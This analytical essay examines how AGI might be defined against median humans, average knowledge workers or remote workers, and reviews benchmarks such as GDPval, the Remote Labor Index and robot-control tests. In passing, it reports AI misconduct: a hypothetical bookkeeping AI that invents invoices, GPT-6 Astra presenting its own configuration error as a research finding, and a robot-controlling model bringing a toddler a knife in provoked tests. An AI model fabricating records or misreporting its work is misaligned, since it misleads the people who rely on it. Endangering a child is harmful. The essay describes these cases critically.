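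The year is easier to overlook. Few adults in 1975 had used a computer, so the median score on any spreadsheet task would have been very low. "The median American adult in 2022, working in English" would be a standard specific enough to measure. Without a place and a date, two careful evaluators could test the same system against the median human and disagree.

### Who counts as employable

Altman's median human is one "that you could hire". It is unclear whom this excludes, but presumably young children and people too ill to work, and perhaps anyone employers would turn down. Removing the lowest scorers raises the median. If ten adults finish a training course with scores of 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100, their median is 55. If employers would hire only the seven who scored 40 or more, the median of those seven is 70. A system that scores 65 would therefore outperform the median adult but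 not the median employable adult.

Employability also depends on the labour market. During a labour shortage, employers hire people they would reject in a recession, so the median employable person is less skilled then. A system could therefore meet the standard in a boom and fail it two years later without any change in its abilities, which is odd for a definition of intelligence. Employability depends on pay too, since someone no firm would employ at $40 an hour might easily find work at $15.

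"Employable" may have less to do with skill than with whether someone can be taught and trusted. Employers seldom expect a recruit to know the job. They want someone who can learn it from ordinary instructions, accept correction and handle the company's bank details without supervision. Altman's longer description, of a remote co-worker whom "you'd be happy with", suggests this sort of confidence as much as any test score. A firm might have to choose between two bookkeeping systems. One scores 85 but sometimes invents an invoice to make the accounts balance, and cannot learn to stop. The other scores 65, asks when it is unsure and rarely repeats a mistake. Many firms would prefer the second, although the first does better than the average working bookkeeper.

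Ng's test could measure much of this teachability, because the judge gives training and feedback during the work. Trustworthiness is harder to assess in a few days, since an employee who steals may behave well for a year first. Employers handle that risk with references, contracts and the threat of prosecution, none of which has an obvious equivalent for software.

### Tools, time and workers who use AI

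A commenter on an essay by the writer Benjamin Todd objects to all definitions based on human ability, because that ability varies by orders of magnitude with the tools and time available. An expert is much better at mathematics with a pencil and paper than without, and better again with the program Mathematica. The objection is correct about the size of the effect but less persuasive as a reason to give up on human standards, since an evaluator can specify the tools that people normally have at work, such as a calculator for an accountant.

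Effort and cost can change a verdict just as much. *Superhuman isn't well specified* discusses a test of 100 questions on which OpenAI's o3 model, announced in late 2024, scored 87.5%. Workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay, averaged about 64%. By score alone, the model was well above the average person, or at least the average Mechanical Turk worker. But it produced 5.7 billion tokens (short pieces of text) to answer the questions, the length of about 5,700 copies of *War and Peace*, and the run cost more than most people earn in a year. AI Impacts distinguishes AI that can match a human at any cost from AI that can do so at a human's cost. An employer would care only about the second, though a scientist might find the first more interesting. Prices for a given level of AI performance have tended to fall quickly, so the difference may be temporary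 for many tasks.

Tools also change what an average person can do from one generation to the next. In a talk published by STVP (2024), a Stanford entrepreneurship programme, the speaker argues that people today are far more capable than their ancestors, with almost no biological change, because they inherit knowledge, the internet and the iPhone. AI is now one of these tools, and the average worker of 2026 may already use it. If bookkeepers score 80 alone and 90 with an AI assistant, a new system that scores 85 outperforms the bookkeepers of a few years ago but not those of today.

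If the workers may use the system being tested, and use it sensibly, it can at best match them, however good it becomes. They could hand in its answers unchanged and get the same score. A bookkeeper who corrected only the mistakes they were sure of would do at least as well as the system alone.

Ng's test does not clearly avoid this problem, since the human professional has internet access and could open a chatbot in the browser. One solution is to limit the workers to tools from before the system existed, such as the ordinary office software of 2021. The test would then compare the system with an earlier kind of worker. Another solution, closer to the decision employers face, is to measure what the person adds. If bookkeepers with the system score 90 and the system alone scores 85, the bookkeepers still add something. If both score 90, the bookkeepers add nothing, at least on that test,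 and the firm would have little reason to pay for both.

### Too high or too low

Some people think that a definition of AGI must be wrong if most humans would fail it. *Barnettian AGI* argues that a plausible definition has to include the vast majority of humans, and criticizes nearly all existing tests for excluding them. Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego make a similar argument in a 2026 *Nature* article, which Johnson describes. They point out that no individual can do every cognitive task, and that industry leaders demand perfect reliability or instant learning from machines but not from individual people. They conclude that if individual humans have general intelligence, current language models have it too.

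This objection applies to a median standard too, because half of all people reach the median on any one task, but far fewer reach it on every task. Suppose there are ten tasks, and people who do well at one are no more likely to do well at the others. The chance of reaching the median on all ten is (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. If the definition requires only nine of the ten, about 1% of people pass, and if it requires five, 62% do. Real abilities tend to go together, so more people would pass than these figures suggest, but most average people would still fail a definition that demands average performance at nearly everything. Requiring fewer tasks would solve this more directly than lowering the standard for each one.

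The opposite complaint is that the average person is too easy to beat. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, considers it "[not] very interesting" that a machine can outperform randomly chosen humans, because employers hire people who specialise in the job. An accountancy firm gains nothing from a system that outperforms only adults who have never seen a balance sheet. Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI compares systems with skilled adults, which fits Todd's view better. Todd's larger concern is that AI able to do nearly everything people can might greatly speed up economic growth and scientific research. The average adult does no scientific research, so a machine that only matched the average adult would not have that effect, however many copies of it a company ran.

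Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply to Chen and colleagues in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that recent claims of AGI depend on weakening the term, which originally meant flexible and reliable competence across a wide range of situations, including new ones. A higher pass mark alone would not satisfy them, because they also think definitions based on economically useful work depart from the original meaning. Their criticism is more about what a test covers than about which person sets the standard. A system that matched average recruits at jobs new to it would show more of the flexibility they want than one that matched experts on a familiar exam.

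An older definition in the list by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues avoids part of the dispute by naming different levels of intelligence separately. It reserves "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. If everybody used those names, Chen and Todd could agree about a machine's abilities and disagree only about which milestone mattered more. The term AGI does not separate these levels, and people who hear that it has arrived may reasonably assume that their own job is at risk.

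For predicting which jobs are at risk, Todd has the better argument where training is long. A hospital chooses between a machine and a qualified radiologist, so how well the median adult reads an X-ray is irrelevant. The argument is weaker for the many jobs that employers fill with beginners. If a firm is hiring a trainee bookkeeper who will score 60 after the training course, a system that scores 65 looks slightly better. But the trainee may reach 80 after a few years in the job, and a system that cannot learn from the work would then be the worse choice. This is a good reason to take Altman's "meta-skill" of learning more seriously than his median.

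## The average knowledge worker and the remote worker

Altman once limited the median human's tasks to what a remote coworker does at a computer. Others have based their definitions of AGI on that limit. Under the average-knowledge-worker criterion, a system is AGI if it can do the job of someone who handles information for a living as well as an average person in that job. It doesn't have to do physical work such as lifting, driving or cooking. A similar criterion is the drop-in remote worker, an AI that a company can take on as it would a remote employee, with similar instructions and oversight.

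### The reply to Karpathy

In October 2025, Miessler wrote a blog post replying to Karpathy's interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. It used a definition of AGI that Miessler's *Claude Tag Is AGI* traces to a post from November 2023.

In his reply to Karpathy, Miessler argues that the standard is low and isn't rising. He says the worst half of knowledge workers had not improved at all since ChatGPT appeared, while AI products had improved enormously. To show that the standard is low, he relies mainly on how much comedy is about incompetent staff, which is rather weak evidence. His claim that workers haven't improved is also doubtful, because they can use ChatGPT too.

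Miessler uses the average worker and the worst half of workers interchangeably, and the two standards are nearly the same. To replace everyone in the worst half, a system has to match the best of them, who is roughly the median worker. A system at the 25th percentile would not be AGI by Miessler's wording, but it would still matter to anyone worried about jobs, because it could already do the work of a quarter of the workforce at least as well as they do.

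Karpathy makes a similar comparison, but to describe agents rather than AGI. In a passage of the interview that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes, Karpathy says an agent should be "almost like an employee or an intern that you would hire". An AI that met this description would come close to Miessler's AGI, so they disagree partly about which milestone to call AGI.

### The drop-in remote worker

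Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularised the idea of the drop-in remote worker in June 2024 with *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay predicting AGI by 2027. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, summarises Aschenbrenner's concept of AGI as technology that can do complex knowledge work at or above the human level. Companies would encounter it as a drop-in remote worker, which would be onboarded like a human recruit, message colleagues, use the firm's software and work independently for weeks to finish a large project. Aschenbrenner thought the chatbots of 2024 lacked knowledge of the company, the ability to work on one problem for a long time, and full use of a computer.

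This description adds conditions that "replace an average knowledge worker" does not mention. One is onboarding, the process of teaching a new employee how the company works. Miessler expects "stitched-together systems" to replace workers, with developers adding features until the product covers most of a job. If engineers need six months to fit such a product to one firm's procedures, it may eventually replace an employee there, but it would not be a drop-in worker, which learns those procedures from the documents and conversations that a new employee would get.

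Another condition is how much oversight the work needs. Suppose a manager spends two hours a week supervising a remote analyst. The firm replaces the analyst with an AI that produces the same reports, but the manager has to spend 15 hours a week checking them. The AI fails the drop-in criterion, while Miessler's wording could support either verdict.

The length of the engagement matters because mistakes and misunderstandings accumulate. A system that can do any two-hour task might still lose track of a month-long project in which the client changes the budget and a colleague leaves. The average knowledge worker routinely handles such projects.

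The drop-in criterion can be too strict for predicting job losses. Companies design jobs for people, so they ask for a clerk who attends meetings and answers messages, even when they only need invoices matched to payments. A program that did the matching could eliminate the clerk's job without being able to attend meetings. The criterion therefore tests generality better than it predicts which jobs will disappear.

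In a draft question on a prediction market, a site where people bet on future events, the author suggested that AGI has arrived when employers hiring for remote positions generally prefer the AI to a human. This test takes price and speed into account, so an AI that is slower and more expensive than a person does not count, but one that is somewhat slower and far cheaper might. The author also considered ignoring cases where a firm hires a person for physical skills, or for legal or public-relations reasons. Because the wording was still unsettled, the author asked people not to bet yet.

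Those other reasons are hard to separate from performance. In a remark reprinted by Willison (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reports that staff dislike it when a colleague's ChatGPT asks them for help, even with work they would happily do if the colleague asked. Getting help from other people is part of most office jobs, and an AI that colleagues avoid will be worse at that part, however capable it is otherwise. An employer might call this dislike prejudice and leave it out of the comparison, but the comparison would then miss a difference in performance.

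### Ng's Turing-AGI Test

Ng's proposed Turing-AGI Test comes closest to an examination for a remote worker. A judge secretly chooses a job, trains the system for it and gives feedback over several days of work. The system and a skilled professional both use a computer with internet access and software such as a web browser and Zoom, but no webcam. The system passes if it does the work as well as the professional.

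The test settles several matters that the phrase "average knowledge worker" leaves blank.

| | Average knowledge worker | Drop-in remote worker | Turing-AGI Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | One knowledge worker's job | Jobs done remotely | Any job a judge can set up on a computer |
| Comparison | An average worker | A human remote hire | A skilled professional |
| Training | Blank | The same as a recruit's | Designed by the judge |
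| Oversight | Blank | The same as a recruit's | Regular feedback |
| Length | Blank | Weeks on one project | Several days |
| Number of jobs | Blank | Blank | Blank |

Ng wanted a new test because companies that promise AGI within months usually use a much lower standard than the public does. Ng has met high-school students who avoid whole fields of study because they think AGI will soon make them pointless. The original Turing test was unsuitable because imitating human typing errors helped programs fool the judges in the Loebner Prize, a competition that ran the test. Developers also tune their models to published benchmarks, at least indirectly. Ng would be pleased if every system failed the new test, because that would calm the hype and make an investment bubble less likely.

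The blank in the last row of the table is important. Suppose a system can do 70% of all remote jobs and judges choose jobs at random. It has a 70% chance of passing with one judge but only about a 3% chance of passing with ten judges in a row (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028). To have an even chance of passing all ten, it would need to do about 93% of remote jobs. One announced pass would therefore be much weaker evidence than ten, and the company could have failed several times before announcing it. Ng's proposal would be stronger if it fixed the number of judges and required developers to report every attempt.

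In *The Batch*, a discussion on the forum of Ng's education company, a user asks whether any human-designed test can be novel enough to stop a system relying on known patterns. Probably none can, but human employees also rely on known patterns. A new call-centre operator, for example, has used a telephone before and has heard customers complain. The test only needs a job that the developers did not specifically prepare the system for, and keeping the choice of job secret mostly ensures this.

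A test lasting several days is also short compared with a job. A judge could see whether the system learned a procedure and took correction, but not whether it would remember an agreement when a client brought it up months later. The drop-in worker's weeks-long project is a harder test in that respect, but it would be expensive to run alongside human professionals.

### Which jobs count

Knowledge work and remote work overlap only partly. A surgeon needs years of study but has to work in an operating theatre, while a call-centre operator may need only a few weeks of training and can work from home. "Knowledge worker" suggests an educated employee, whereas "remote worker" describes where someone can do the job, and only the second is easy to check.

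In 2020 the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated that 37% of American jobs could be done entirely from home, and that these jobs paid 46% of all wages. They based the estimate on surveys of what each occupation involves, not on how many people actually work from home. A system that could do all of these jobs and nothing else would meet the remote-worker criterion but not the one in OpenAI's charter, which requires "most" economically valuable work, because the jobs account for less than half of the total by either headcount or pay.

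The boundary should depend on whether an employer could fill a particular job with someone who never comes in, because jobs within the same occupation differ in this respect. A nurse who advises patients by telephone would count, but a nurse on a hospital ward would not, although both spend much of the day recording and interpreting information. A teacher who tutors adults online would count, but a primary-school teacher would not, because parents and schools also rely on the teacher to look after the children. Dingel and Neiman's method classed nearly all teaching jobs as possible from home, at a time when pandemic school closures had just left many parents to look after their children during the school day.

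Site engineers are harder to classify because they divide their time between desk work and the building site. Suppose each of a firm's five site engineers spends 24 hours of a 40-hour week on drawings, calculations and reports, and 16 hours inspecting the building. None of them could do the whole job from home, and a system that did all the desk work could not do the whole job either. But it would leave only 80 hours of inspection a week, enough for two engineers, so the firm could cut the other three posts.

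Occupations such as site engineering are a serious problem for forecasts that set the coverage at, say, 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Software alone can't reach the target in that occupation, but leaving site engineers out ignores work that software could take over. Listing tasks instead of jobs avoids the choice, but then the criterion is no longer about an average worker's job.

### An average of unlike jobs

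Even with an agreed list of jobs, "average" has no obvious meaning across them. Invoice clerks and translators are both knowledge workers, but nobody can say whether processing 100 invoices a day is better or worse than translating 2,000 words.

An evaluator can convert output from different jobs to a common scale, but the choice of scale can decide whether a system matches the average worker. Suppose the average clerk processes 100 invoices a day and the average translator translates 2,000 words. A system can process 120 invoices or translate 1,700 words a day, and quality is equal throughout. If the two jobs count equally, the system averages 102.5% of human output per day, which puts it ahead, but it also averages about 100.5% of the human time per invoice or word, which puts it behind.

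| | Output relative to the average | Percentile among workers |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices | 120% | 70th |
| Translation | 85% | 10th |
| Mean of the two | 102.5% | 40th |

The system is slightly better than average by relative output but well below average by percentile. Its percentile is low because the translators in this example all work at similar speeds, so a small shortfall in translation speed puts it behind nearly all of them. Both calculations are correct. Converting everything to money would give a third answer, which would change with the price of translation.

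The combined score wouldn't help an employer either, because the translation agency would still find the system slow and the accounts department would still be pleased with it. It makes more sense to compare the system with the average clerk and the average translator separately and report which comparisons it passed. "Average knowledge worker" then stands for a list of occupations, and the definition has to state in how many of them a system must pass the comparison.

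### Will robots follow soon?

Some people exclude physical work on principle because they want the term AGI to describe a mind. The prediction-market question excludes it for this reason, which does not depend on how good robots become.

A different argument for excluding physical work from the definition is that capable robots will arrive within a few years of AI that can do most knowledge work. Supporters expect such AI to speed up the writing of robot software, and they expect investors to put in large sums once success looks close. The exclusion makes little practical difference if they are right, but if they are wrong, a system could meet the definition for decades while people still did most of the 63% of jobs that cannot be done from home.

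Predictions about robots have a poor record. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) quotes a Wall Street analyst who said in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and a South Korean minister who predicted in 2005 that every household in the country would have a robot by 2020.

Recent forecasts have sometimes underestimated progress in robotics. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson, who believed home robots were 15 years away, published a set of challenges for humanoid robots, such as buttoning and hanging up a dress shirt. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that robots beat the test within months. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes similarly fast progress at Anthropic. In August 2025 its Claude Opus 4.1 model could not connect to a robot dog without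 human help. By June 2026 Claude Opus 4.7, working alone, was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team at all the tasks the teams had completed. The teams were employees with no expertise in robotics, so the result compares the model with beginners, and Ilie and colleagues say that robotics is far from solved.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) put language models in control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten household and light industrial tasks, a model had five practice attempts and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It was then tested on ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. The procedure is a little like Ng's in that the model gets a short period of training before the job.

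OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra never failed at playing a given tune on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart. But across all the models, only five dishes reached the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. Nearly any adult can load a washing machine, while far fewer can play a tune from a written melody, so ranking the tasks by how hard people find them would have been a bad guide to what the robot could do.

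Real robots are slower and more expensive than these scores suggest. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), a study by Playground, a company that evaluates robot-control systems, found that the best language model completed one in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading test with physical robots. Each completed task took about 30 minutes and cost $115 in model use alone. At $20 an hour, the same money would pay a person for nearly six hours.

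Playground also found very fast improvement. The share of tasks on five benchmarks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time grew from 17% to 25% over one year, then reached 43% in the next three months. If the recent pace continued for another year, the best model would complete about nine in ten of the hardest tasks, in about three minutes and for $12 each. At the pace of the past two years, it would complete about a quarter. How soon robots would follow depends largely on which forecast is closer, and three months is a short period from which to project a year.

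In the same study, language models that were better at coding were generally also better at controlling robots. Across 21 models, the rank correlation between the two skills was 0.81, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Language models also hold the top two places in Playground's index, above every system designed specifically for robots. These results support the idea that general progress in AI carries over to robotics. However, Astra and Fable 5.2 are much better with robots than their coding scores predict, and Playground believes that their developers trained them specifically for robot control. Physical skill may therefore need its own investment rather than coming automatically with better office AI.

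Good judgement in written answers can also fail to carry over to physical tasks. Bhamidipaty and colleagues gave five Claude models six everyday scenarios, first as written questions and then as situations in which the model controlled a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved safely in the written version. With the robot they often misunderstood their surroundings, and the small model Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so this rate is weak evidence about ordinary use. The results do show that an employer could not rely on a written interview when hiring such a system for physical work.

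Factories are easier for robots than homes because the same parts arrive in the same place. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a new Google DeepMind model in November 2026 that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Humanoid robots picked loose metal brackets out of bins and put them in the right containers, succeeding 96% of the time. One model kept track of the work while the new one controlled the arms and hands.

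The companies call this a proof of concept. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 points out in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that the companies did not disclose how many attempts the robots made, how long the task took or how fast the line was moving. What counted as a success also matters. If the 96% applies to each bracket, a robot would fill a ten-bracket container without a mistake only about 66% of the time (0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66), and someone would have to check the containers for mistakes.

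The same model was less reliable at other jobs. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that it closed the lid of a toolbox in 93% of attempts, up from 0% for the previous model. It took a hanging mug down and put it on a table in 75%, up from 29%, and swept rubbish into a dustpan with a brush in 52%, up from 0%. These gains make it believable that robots will take over much repetitive factory work within a few years of AI that can do most office jobs. It is much less believable that they will replace a ward nurse that soon, because a nurse has to lift frightened patients safely every time, in rooms where the arrangement keeps changing.

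## Whether success on work tasks shows that an AI can do a job

Most evidence about AI and work comes from tests on separate tasks, such as writing a report or fixing a faulty program, while most work criteria are about whole jobs. People often conclude from an AI's success on some office tasks that it could do the rest of the job, but nobody would conclude that a robot could do the rest of a factory job because it puts 96% of brackets into the right container.

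### The argument from tasks to jobs

The usual reasoning goes like this:

1. A job is a bundle of tasks.
2. An evaluator can separate those tasks and list all the important ones.
3. A system that does each task well on its own would also do it well as part of the job.
4. So a system that does every task on the list can do the job.

Few people dispute that a job is a bundle of tasks. Researchers who study automation often start from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which lists the tasks in each one. The list may be incomplete, though, if part of the job is something nobody thinks of as a task. The tasks may also affect one another, so that doing them all together is harder than doing each one alone.

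One way to avoid the problem is to define AGI by tasks rather than jobs. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asks whether Anthropic's latest model can match the majority of specialists at "most intellectual tasks you can do with a computer", and answers "almost". Mollick admits that this leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. The definition is consistent, but an employer couldn't use it to decide whether to replace a worker with AI.

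### What the list leaves out

*If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?*, an essay from early 2025, grew out of a discussion among people from AI laboratories, universities and companies. It opens with a joke that AI may solve the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers, before it can reliably plan a weekend trip to Boston. It gives the example of a support specialist at a software company. An evaluator could test an AI on a hundred customer questions, but the job also involves learning which problems keep coming back, remembering new bugs and fixes, and deciding when to interrupt a colleague for help.

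Much of what employees know about a task isn't in the instructions. To measure how much this matters, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) shortened the instructions in *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of AI on professional work, to 42% of their original length on average. They removed hints about where to find data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out what they had left out. An employee would have known some of it from earlier work and asked about the rest.

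Test designers also usually decide in advance what the task is. METR had models design new AI evaluations in November 2026, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Five months earlier, METR (2026) had given Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 an open-ended research task and found that it made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritise. Choosing the question is a large part of research. An invoice clerk seldom has to decide what to work on, so this objection is much weaker for clerical jobs.

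Employees also learn over months. The 2025 essay reports broad agreement among its authors that learning and memory would be among the biggest barriers, and that overcoming them would take significant changes in how engineers design AI systems. A one-day test can't show whether they were right, and it would favour an unchanging system over a trainee who starts slightly behind but keeps improving.

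Finally, someone has to be responsible for mistakes. Patwardhan and colleagues asked experts to rate the tasks on which GPT-5's work had lost to a human's. They rated about 3% of the losses "catastrophic", meaning the work would, for example, insult a customer or give a wrong diagnosis. GPT-5 lost on roughly 61% of tasks, so about 2% of all its work was catastrophic. At one task a day, that is about four catastrophes in a working year. The ratings covered only GPT-5's losses, and the human experts must sometimes make terrible mistakes too. But an employee with that record would probably lose the job, and most people are more careful because they know this. A firm can't threaten software in the same way, so the manager who relied on it is responsible and will want to check its work.

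### The weakest task

The economist Michael Kremer gave the standard model of a job whose tasks depend on one another in 1993. It is called the O-ring theory, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In Kremer's model, the value of the output depends on the quality of every task multiplied together, so one bad component can ruin an otherwise excellent product. With qualities q₁ to qₙ between 0 and 1, and 1 meaning perfect work,

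output = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ.

Suppose a job has ten tasks. A person does all ten fairly well, while an AI system does nine almost perfectly and the tenth badly.

| Who does the work | Quality of nine tasks | Quality of the tenth | Average quality | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.90 each | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| System | 0.99 each | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.27 |
| System for nine, person for the tenth | 0.99 each | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.82 |

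The system beats the person on 90% of the tasks and on average quality, but produces about a fifth less. It would still meet a definition of AGI that requires human-level performance on 90% of tasks, because work criteria normally count the tasks a system passes as if each had value on its own.

In the last row, the person does only one task in ten, but output is three times what the system produces alone, so the firm has a good reason to keep them, at least until the system improves at that task.

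This argument applies to some jobs more than others. If a clerk processes 100 invoices and gets ten wrong, the other 90 are still correct, so adding is closer to the truth than multiplying. A contract with one disastrous clause, or a bridge design with one wrong load, is more like the shuttle. Firms can also redesign the work so that the weak task matters less, for example by asking customers to fill in a form instead of interviewing them.

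The weakest task also changes over time. Anson Ho's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) gives the example of the podcast at Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, where he is a researcher. The staff used to prepare mainly by writing questions in advance. If an AI wrote better questions, the podcast's quality would then be limited by how well the host understood the answers and followed them up. Ho thinks such shifts can go on for a surprisingly long time, because people often don't notice a bottleneck until they reach it. People who expect a job to end once AI can do its most obvious task will therefore tend to predict its end too early.

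### Twenty steps in a row

Long projects are also difficult because the success rates of their steps multiply. If a system succeeds at each step 95% of the time and any failure ruins the project, its chance of finishing a 20-step project is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. At 99% per step, the chance is 82%. To finish 90% of such projects, the system would need to succeed at about 99.5% of the steps.

By the same arithmetic, an office worker who gets 5% of steps wrong would also fail most 20-step projects if nobody noticed the mistakes. In practice, people reread their work, colleagues find errors and clients complain, so most mistakes can be fixed and don't make the project fail.

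AI agents can check and retry too. Suppose an agent notices 80% of its failed steps and retries each of those once. The chance that a step ends in failure falls from 5% to 1.2%: a 1% chance of an unnoticed failure, plus a 0.2% chance of a noticed failure whose retry also fails. The chance that all 20 steps succeed rises from 36% to 79%. Noticing more failures would then help more than adding retries, because unlimited retries would raise the success rate only to 81%, while an agent that noticed every failure would reach 95% with a single retry per failed step.

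There is good evidence that AI does better when it checks its work. More than half of the PDF files that GPT-5 produced for GDPval contained stray black squares. When Patwardhan and colleagues told it to convert its work to images and inspect them, the squares disappeared, and the share of slide presentations with glaring format errors fell from 86% to 64%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced METR's time-horizon measure, attributes the growing length of tasks that AI can complete mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

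Checking helps less when the system doesn't understand what went wrong. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other AI models. Astra set the models' output limit too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It noticed the missing answers but reported them as an important finding about the models. Rerunning the experiment with the same settings would have produced the same result.

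Retries are also not independent of one another. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would help only with the tasks that had mixed results.

But when failures cluster, the chain arithmetic can also underestimate how often a system finishes a project. If a system fails at 5% of steps because it completely misunderstands one project in twenty, it still finishes the other 95% of projects. Whether clustered failures are better for an employer depends on how soon someone notices the misunderstood projects.

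### Experts compare finished work

GDPval is the broadest of the main tests of AI on paid work. Patwardhan and colleagues took the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of American GDP and chose the mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages in each. Workers in these 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task includes a request, often with files attached, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or a slide presentation. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average. For a set of 220 tasks, other experts from the same occupation compared the human's work with the AI's without being told which was which, though they could sometimes guess, for example when Grok referred to itself by name.

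When the test was released in 2025, the graders rated work by the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the human's on 47.6% of tasks. By February 2026, according to Epoch AI, GPT-5.2 had matched the experts and Claude Opus 4.6 had probably passed them.

Matching someone with 14 years' experience is harder than matching the average knowledge worker, so GPT-5.2 would probably have beaten the average knowledge worker on these tasks. The results are weaker evidence that it could do a job, because the tasks exclude contact with other people, unwritten knowledge and companies' own software, and the system gets one attempt at each fully specified request. The tasks also exclude physical work, so the scores are little evidence of whether an AI meets a criterion that covers most jobs in the economy.

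Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, argue that GDPval tests the wrong work. They think AI's effects are very uneven and that a test should concentrate on the fields where the best models will matter most. Their rival test covers chip design, quantitative trading and nine other fields, and leaves out government and real estate. This selection is sensible for comparing expensive models, but GDPval's method is better for a work criterion, which is about the work people do rather than the work for which a firm would buy the best AI.

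The study also shows how much of the benefit disappears once somebody checks the work. An expert took 404 minutes per task on average and GPT-5 took about four and a half, which makes it 90 times as fast. But reviewing its work took an expert 109 minutes. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39%, and Patwardhan and colleagues assumed that the expert would redo the task whenever it lost. The expected time is therefore

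4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes,

which is only 1.12 times as fast as the expert working alone. Even if GPT-5 never lost, the review would limit the gain to about 3.6 times. This is a little unfair to the model, since a supervisor would often review a human's work too, and many of its losing answers would need corrections rather than a fresh start. But a system that needs nearly two hours of expert review a day hardly meets the drop-in standard, under which it should need no more oversight than a human recruit.

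### Clients judge whole projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 complete freelance projects, such as architectural plans, animated videos and small computer games. The researchers bought most of the projects from freelancers on Upwork, who supplied the client's brief, the input files and the finished work. Three evaluators compared each agent's work with the freelancer's and decided by majority vote whether it was at least as good and would be accepted by a reasonable client. The evaluators agreed 94% of the time.

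The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects, or about six of them. Freelancers had earned $1,720 for those projects, and the whole set was worth $143,991, so Manus's score weighted by pay was 1.2%. Graders judged 46% of the agents' submissions to be of poor quality and 36% to be incomplete, and nearly 18% contained corrupted files. One video lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. The successes were mostly in sound editing, image generation, report writing and interactive charts.

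These scores date from October 2025. Models have improved so much since then that 2.5% is not a useful estimate of what GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would score. Mazeika and colleagues had already found that newer models generally beat older ones in direct comparisons, including on projects where both failed.

### Why the two tests disagreed

The two tests came out within weeks of each other and gave nearly opposite impressions.

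| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the work | Professionals in 44 occupations | Freelancers in 23 categories of work |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Median human time | 5 hours (published tasks) | 11.5 hours |
| Best score at release | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5's score | 39% | 1.7% |

GPT-5 took both tests, so a difference between models can't explain the gap. Task length explains part of it. If every hour of work had the same independent chance of failure, a 39% success rate on five-hour tasks would imply about 11% on 11.5-hour tasks. That rough estimate is still more than six times the actual rate of 1.7%.

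Both tests compared the AI's work with a professional's, so the gap between their results probably doesn't arise because pleasing a client is harder than winning a comparison. GDPval's rule was also strict, since usable work could still lose. Experts rated only about 29% of GPT-5's losing answers as bad or catastrophic. They considered most of the others usable but worse than the human's, and preferred some of them. If GDPval had required only usable work, GPT-5 would have scored about 82%, and the gap would have been wider.

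The kind of work probably matters most. GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and presentations, which language models produce fairly well. Freelance projects are often visual, and the agents couldn't reliably see what was wrong with what they had made. In one project, a house's appearance changed from one view to the next. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many failures to this inability to check and fix the work, especially in architecture, game development and web development.

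Both tests supply everything the worker needs to know and leave out conversation with the client. The Remote Labor Index comes closer to testing for a drop-in remote worker, because it covers whole projects that somebody paid for. But it excludes teamwork and projects that needed a client's involvement, so an agent could score 100% and still work badly with colleagues or clients.

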